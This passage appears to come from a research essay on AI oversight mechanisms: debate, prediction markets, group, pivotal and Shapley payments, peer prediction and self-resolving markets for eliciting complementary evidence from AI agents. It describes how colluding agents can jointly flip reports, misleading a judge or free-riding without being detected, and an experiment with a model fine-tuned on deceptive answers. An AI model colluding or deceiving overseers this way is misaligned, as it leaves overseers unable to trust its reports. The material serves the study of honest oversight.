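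In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) compared human and model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about little-known science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Neither copy had private evidence or a source text that the judge couldn't see, so the experiments tested whether arguments could correct a judge's mistaken beliefs.

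People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so each result is based on far fewer people. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

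The results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had judges deliberate in groups. In groups of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse groups, those in the minority corrected a wrong answer more often than they gave up a right one.

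Earlier experiments hid evidence from the judge by letting only the debaters read a passage. But both debaters had the whole passage, so either could have quoted the decisive line without the other's help.

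## Can the overseer fix this by changing the questions, the payments or the channel?

The price of a security on the XOR of two fair bits never moves, because neither Alice nor Bob can express a bit by estimating the XOR. An overseer can fix this by opening a second market on Alice's bit, which gives her a way to reveal it and a reward for doing so. Suppose both markets use the logarithmic rule and open at 0.5. Alice moves the price of her bit to 0 or 1 and earns 0.69. Bob reads that price, works out the XOR and earns 0.69 in the other market. The overseer's bill doubles, and somebody has to check Alice's bit as well as the XOR before paying.

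### Asking about the parts

*Designing Informative Securities*, by Chen and colleagues, shows that a set of securities is enough if it meets two conditions, and calls such a set *informative* about the event. The set must be separable, which means traders can never all agree on wrong prices for it, and the overseer must be able to calculate the event's probability from the final prices. A security that pays $1 whatever happens meets only the first condition, because traders always know its correct price but that price reveals nothing about the event. The securities on Alice's bit and on the XOR meet both. Alice might still mislead Bob at first to profit from correcting him later, but the prices converge to the truth in equilibrium, by the paper's extension of Ostrovsky's theorem to sets of securities.

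An overseer who doesn't know how the knowledge is split needs many more securities. Chen and colleagues prove that a market is informative about every event under every split only if it is *complete*, meaning that it has enough securities to price every possible state separately. With 30 bits, there are more than a billion states. Asking about a single event doesn't help much, because the number of securities must still be at least the number of "yes" states or "no" states, whichever is smaller, minus one. For the parity of ten bits, that means at least 511 securities.

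The proof constructs another XOR. If there are too few securities, there are two different mixtures of "yes" states, Y1 and Y2, that have the same expected payoff as each other on every security, and two different mixtures of "no" states, N1 and N2, that also match each other. Suppose all four mixtures are equally likely. One trader knows whether the state comes from the pair {Y1, N1} or the pair {Y2, N2}. The other knows whether it comes from {Y1, N2} or {Y2, N1}. Together they know the answer, but each expects the same payoffs whichever signal it gets, so no price moves.

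If the overseer does know who holds what, one security is enough. For example, it could pay $1 if Alice's bit is 0 and $10 if it is 1, plus $100 if Bob's bit is 0 and $1,000 if it is 1. If Alice holds a 1 and Bob a 0, Alice moves the price to $560. Bob can tell from this that she holds a 1, so he moves the price to $110, and the overseer can read both bits from the digits of that price. Traders might find such a security strange. If the overseer has to choose from a list of more natural ones, finding the smallest informative set is NP-hard, even when every security on the list pays either $1 or nothing.

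Large sets of related securities are also hard to price. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) studies markets that let traders bet on combinations of events under the logarithmic rule. Each possible outcome has a weight of e^(q/b), where q is the number of shares sold that pay out in that outcome and b sets how quickly prices respond to trades. The price of a bet is the total weight of the outcomes in which it pays, divided by the total weight of all outcomes. With 30 yes-or-no events, this requires adding more than a billion terms.

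No efficient way to compute the prices is known, even if traders can bet only on pairs of events, such as "A or B". If they buy enough of these bets, nearly all the probability falls on the outcomes that satisfy every bet, so the prices depend on how many such outcomes there are. Counting them is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The subsidy is a smaller problem. A market on all combinations of 30 events costs the sponsor no more than 30 separate markets, which is at most 20.8 in the units used above. For bets on rankings, the paper also gives an approximate pricing method that limits the sponsor's loss.

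An overseer who knows that the answer is the parity of ten particular bits, each held by a different agent, can avoid most of this by adding nine markets, one for each bit except the last. But the overseer often doesn't know this. In the company accounts example, two ledger entries together prove fraud, and an overseer who knew which two to ask about could read them directly.

### Making it cheaper to investigate

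A stalled market can also start moving again if an agent learns something new. Galanis and Mikhalishchev let traders buy extra signals before each announcement. In their example, a machine has up to three faulty parts. One trader knows whether the number of faulty parts is odd, the other knows whether it is one of 1 and 2 or one of 0 and 3, and both expect 1.5.

Suppose no part is faulty, and the first trader buys a test that always returns "clear" when there are no faults and returns it half the time otherwise. The trader already knows that the number of faults is 0 or 2. After a "clear", its estimate falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The second trader knows that the number is 0 or 3. If it were 3, the first trader would have known that it was odd. The test doesn't distinguish 1 from 3, so the first trader's estimate would have stayed at 1.5. The second trader can therefore rule out 3 and move the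 price to 0. Under the quadratic rule, the first trader earns 0.81 minus the price of the test, while the second earns 1.44 without buying anything.

This kind of market improves suddenly as research gets cheaper. Galanis and Mikhalishchev assume that a signal's price is c times the amount of uncertainty it removes. A trader who knows that the number is 0 or 3 starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Research that shifts the trader's probability of 3 by a small amount d, up or down, changes its estimate of the number by 3d. Under the quadratic rule, that research earns the trader 9d² on average and costs about 2cd², so it is worth buying only if c is below 4.5.

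Just below that threshold, the trader buys very little research, but its estimate now moves away from 1.5. If the number were 1 or 2, research would still not be worth buying, and the estimate would stay at 1.5. The other trader can therefore tell whether the number is an extreme, and combines this with its own signal to find the exact number. The market's estimate jumps from the prior to the exact answer. A poll that averages the traders' separate estimates improves only gradually, because each trader would have to buy nearly all the information itself.

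Cheap research can make the error in the XOR's price small, but it never guarantees the right price, because agents who are already almost certain won't pay to check. Under the quadratic rule, a test that settles the question is worth 0.25 to an agent whose estimate is 0.5, but only 0.0099 to an agent whose estimate is 0.99. If the test costs 0.01, the first agent will buy it and the second won't, so a 1% chance of being wrong might remain.

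An overseer can remove even this error by changing the payoff. Suppose the security pays $1 if the XOR is 1, plus 10 cents if Alice's bit is 1. It then pays a different amount in each state ($0, $1, $1.10 or $0.10), so the market will reach the right price if research is cheap enough. How cheap it must be depends on how the knowledge is split, which the overseer may not know. As with the second market, somebody also has to check Alice's bit before paying out.

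### Paying for the joint result

Changing only the scoring rule does not fix the problem for the XOR of two fair bits. Revealing the first bit leaves the estimate at 0.5, and no scoring rule rewards an agent for leaving the estimate unchanged. Chen and Waggoner prove that the two bits are complements under every scoring rule when each bit is 1 with a probability anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

The choice of rule does matter for more ordinary evidence. Suppose a program has a 90% chance of being safe, and two agents each have the result of an independent test that is right 80% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, the first result revealed is worth 0.073 on average and the second 0.059, so each agent wants to go first. Under the quadratic rule, the values are 0.015 and 0.019, so each would rather go second. After one bad result the program is still probably safe, but after two it is probably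 unsafe, and the quadratic rule gives more weight to this combined effect.

Paying the agents as a group does more to encourage truthful reporting. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012) analyzes mechanisms that ask agents for their information instead of their estimates, then combine the reports into one probability. The *group-rewarding* version pays every agent the score of that final probability. Each agent then does best by reporting truthfully if the others do, even if it already knows what they will report.

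With the XOR, Alice now has a reason to reveal her bit. The table shows what each agent receives under the quadratic rule, measured as an improvement on the opening estimate of 0.5. The mechanism treats every report as true.

| Alice's report | Bob's report | Final estimate | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Right | 0.25 |
| True | None | 0.5 | 0 |
| None | None | 0.5 | 0 |
| True | False | Wrong | −0.75 |
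| False | False | Right | 0.25 |

In the last row, both agents flip their bits. This leaves the XOR unchanged, so they produce the right answer and earn as much as two honest agents. That is harmless if the overseer wants only the XOR, but anyone who used the reported bits for another purpose would have both wrong. A correct answer therefore isn't evidence of honest reports. Lying is still risky for the agents, because the answer is certain to be wrong if only one of them lies. Mutual silence is an equilibrium too, since neither agent gains by being the only one to report.

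Group payment is known to encourage free-riding, because an agent that contributes nothing receives as much as the others. The strength of that temptation depends on the information structure. Suppose finding a bit takes effort worth 0.1. If the answer is an XOR and Bob finds his bit, Alice nets 0.15 by finding hers and nothing by staying idle, so she does the work. If both could find the same decisive bit, she nets 0.25 by letting Bob find it and 0.15 by finding it too. Group payment therefore works best for complements, where ordinary market payments fail. But paying the full score to each of a thousand agents would multiply the total payment by a thousand, and dividing one score among them would leave each with 0.00025, much less than the 0.1 that the effort is worth.

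Conitzer considers two ways to pay only those who contribute. A *pivotal* payment is the difference between the final score and what the score would have been without the agent's report. A *Shapley* payment averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have reported. The table shows each agent's average payment under the quadratic rule when all agents report honestly.

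| Payment rule | Each holds half of an XOR | Both hold the same decisive bit |
|---|---|---|
| Market, in order of reporting | 0, then 0.25 | 0.25, then 0 |
| Group | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Pivotal | 0.25 each | 0 each |
| Shapley | 0.125 each | 0.125 each |

The pivotal and Shapley rules both pay nothing to an agent with nothing to add. The pivotal rule pays twice for an XOR, because both agents' bits are needed, and nothing for a duplicated bit, because the other agent's copy would have been enough. Shapley payments always add up to the value of the information, but calculating them means estimating how well every possible group of agents would have done, and 30 agents can form more than a billion groups. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls the method intractable for teams of the size used in industry.

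Developers who train teams of language models face the same choice. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the rest, as a persistent problem. In an example from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a team reward gives a member that made only wrong claims as much as the members that found the real errors. Shapley credit divides the reward for a shared finding and penalizes each member for its own wrong claims. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead compares the team's result with what it would have achieved without a given agent, much like a pivotal payment. This often improved two-agent teams' performance on mathematics problems, but the gains varied across models and datasets. Mathematics problems like these don't test whether agents reveal evidence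 that only they have.

All of these payments depend on someone eventually learning the answer. If the overseer instead pays the group based on a judge's opinion, every agent has an incentive to mislead the judge in the same direction, and none has a reason to object.

### Giving everything to one reader

If agents report their information directly, the overseer may not need a market, because a single reader could read all the evidence and state the pooled answer. Conitzer thought this impractical because it was hard to imagine a mechanism that could turn a remark such as "the candidate's staff seem motivated" into a probability and pay for it accordingly. The paper's practical design divides the work between *information agents*, who report what they know in plain language, and *probability agents*, who trade on what each report implies.

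Language models can now do the second job. The model in Qian's experiment could solve an XOR once it saw both signals, and the models in the hidden-profile tests did far better when given all the facts than after a discussion. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found that pairs of language models did worse on most of its 32 tasks than the stronger member of each pair did alone.

Further discussion may not help once the models have the same evidence. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three different models the same search results and asked how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time, only a small improvement because the models tended to make mistakes on the same questions. When the models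 debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models talking others out of correct answers.

An overseer has little reason to use markets and debates unless the reports are long, incomplete or false.

The evidence may be too long for any reader, so the agents would have to summarize it and choose what to leave out. Filtering it one piece at a time isn't safe either, because when the answer depends on the parity of several bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), each bit looks irrelevant on its own.

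Reports may also be false. If two agents test for the same flaw, each with a test that is right 80% of the time, and the flaw has an even chance of being present, honest reports match 68% of the time. If one agent always reported the opposite of what it found, the reports would match only 32% of the time, and the reader would notice after enough cases. This check doesn't work for the halves of an XOR, because Bob's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Alice reports. If Alice lies, the reader confidently gives the wrong answer. A reader who can't inspect the original file has to rely on Alice having a reason to tell the truth.

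Pooling evidence can still make a later debate more useful. Cross-examination works only if both debaters have seen the inputs, which they have if both received everyone's evidence. They can then help a weaker judge with the reasoning, although neither can tell whether the evidence is genuine.

### When nobody ever learns the answer

Economists have developed ways to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. *Peer prediction* pays an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one agent's answer is before and after seeing another's. The second agent's score is

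log P(first agent's answer given the second's) − log P(first agent's answer).

In the example with two tests that are each 80% accurate and a flaw that has even odds of being present, a positive result on one test raises the probability that the other is also positive from 0.5 to 0.68. An agent that reports honestly scores 0.31 when the results match and −0.45 when they don't, for an average of 0.07. An agent that always reports "positive" averages −0.07, and one that always reports the opposite of its true result averages −0.21.

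Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the agents and experts share a common prior, and that no other equilibrium pays more. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough agents and experts with varied priors. The theorems don't rule out collusion. In the test example, two agents that both reverse their results still match 68% of the time, so they earn the same 0.07 as honest ones. The overseer then gets the wrong answer, unlike in the XOR example, where reversing both halves leaves the answer unchanged.

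Peer prediction has worked well in experiments. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Models asked to judge the answers directly did worse than chance at recognizing deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

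In these experiments, the agents all answered the same questions, so an honest answer from one helped predict the others'. With an XOR, Alice's bit doesn't help predict Bob's. The probability of his bit stays at 0.5, so both terms in the formula are log 0.5 and her score is zero whether she tells the truth, lies or says the same thing every time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) gives a related example from economic research assisted by language models. One of its methods was meant to reward honest grading by comparing each grade with a statistic that was independent of the grader's information. An internal reviewer rejected the scheme because it couldn't reward honesty.

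A *self-resolving market* tries to combine the agents' information as well as reward honesty. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a design in which agents report estimates one at a time, and the market has a fixed chance of ending after each report. The market uses the final agent's estimate in place of the true outcome, because that agent has seen every earlier report. It pays most agents according to how much closer they moved the estimate to the final one, and pays the last few a flat fee.

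Agents near the end receive a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final agent. Earlier agents have less influence, since more independent signals arrive after theirs. If every agent has a test that is right 80% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' bound requires 21 later results to guarantee that an agent can shift the final estimate by no more than 0.01 on average. If the tests are right only 60% of the time, it requires 149. Since the market ends at random, agents don't know in advance whether they will receive the flat fee, so they still have a reason to report honestly.

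*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is skeptical of paying traders according to a market's own final price, and compares such a market to a bubble with no underlying value. In one case it discusses, researchers used final prices to settle markets on whether scientific findings would replicate, because the replications were taking too long. The markets had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their accuracy doesn't show that self-resolving markets work.

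The guarantee for self-resolving markets also fails when signals are complements. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that different signals always lead to different estimates, and that signals are independent once the answer is known. Both assumptions fail when Alice and Bob each hold one bit of an XOR. Each reports 0.5, the final estimate is 0.5, and everyone who isn't on the flat fee earns nothing. Adding more agents doesn't help if each holds one bit of a longer XOR.

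An overseer could make peer prediction usable again by giving each file to two agents. Their reports on the same file should match, so each can be checked against the other, and a reader can combine the files to work out the XOR. This doubles the reading, and it works only if the two agents don't coordinate their lies or make the same mistakes. Using different models for the two copies may not prevent shared mistakes, since the errors of Kota's three models had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69.
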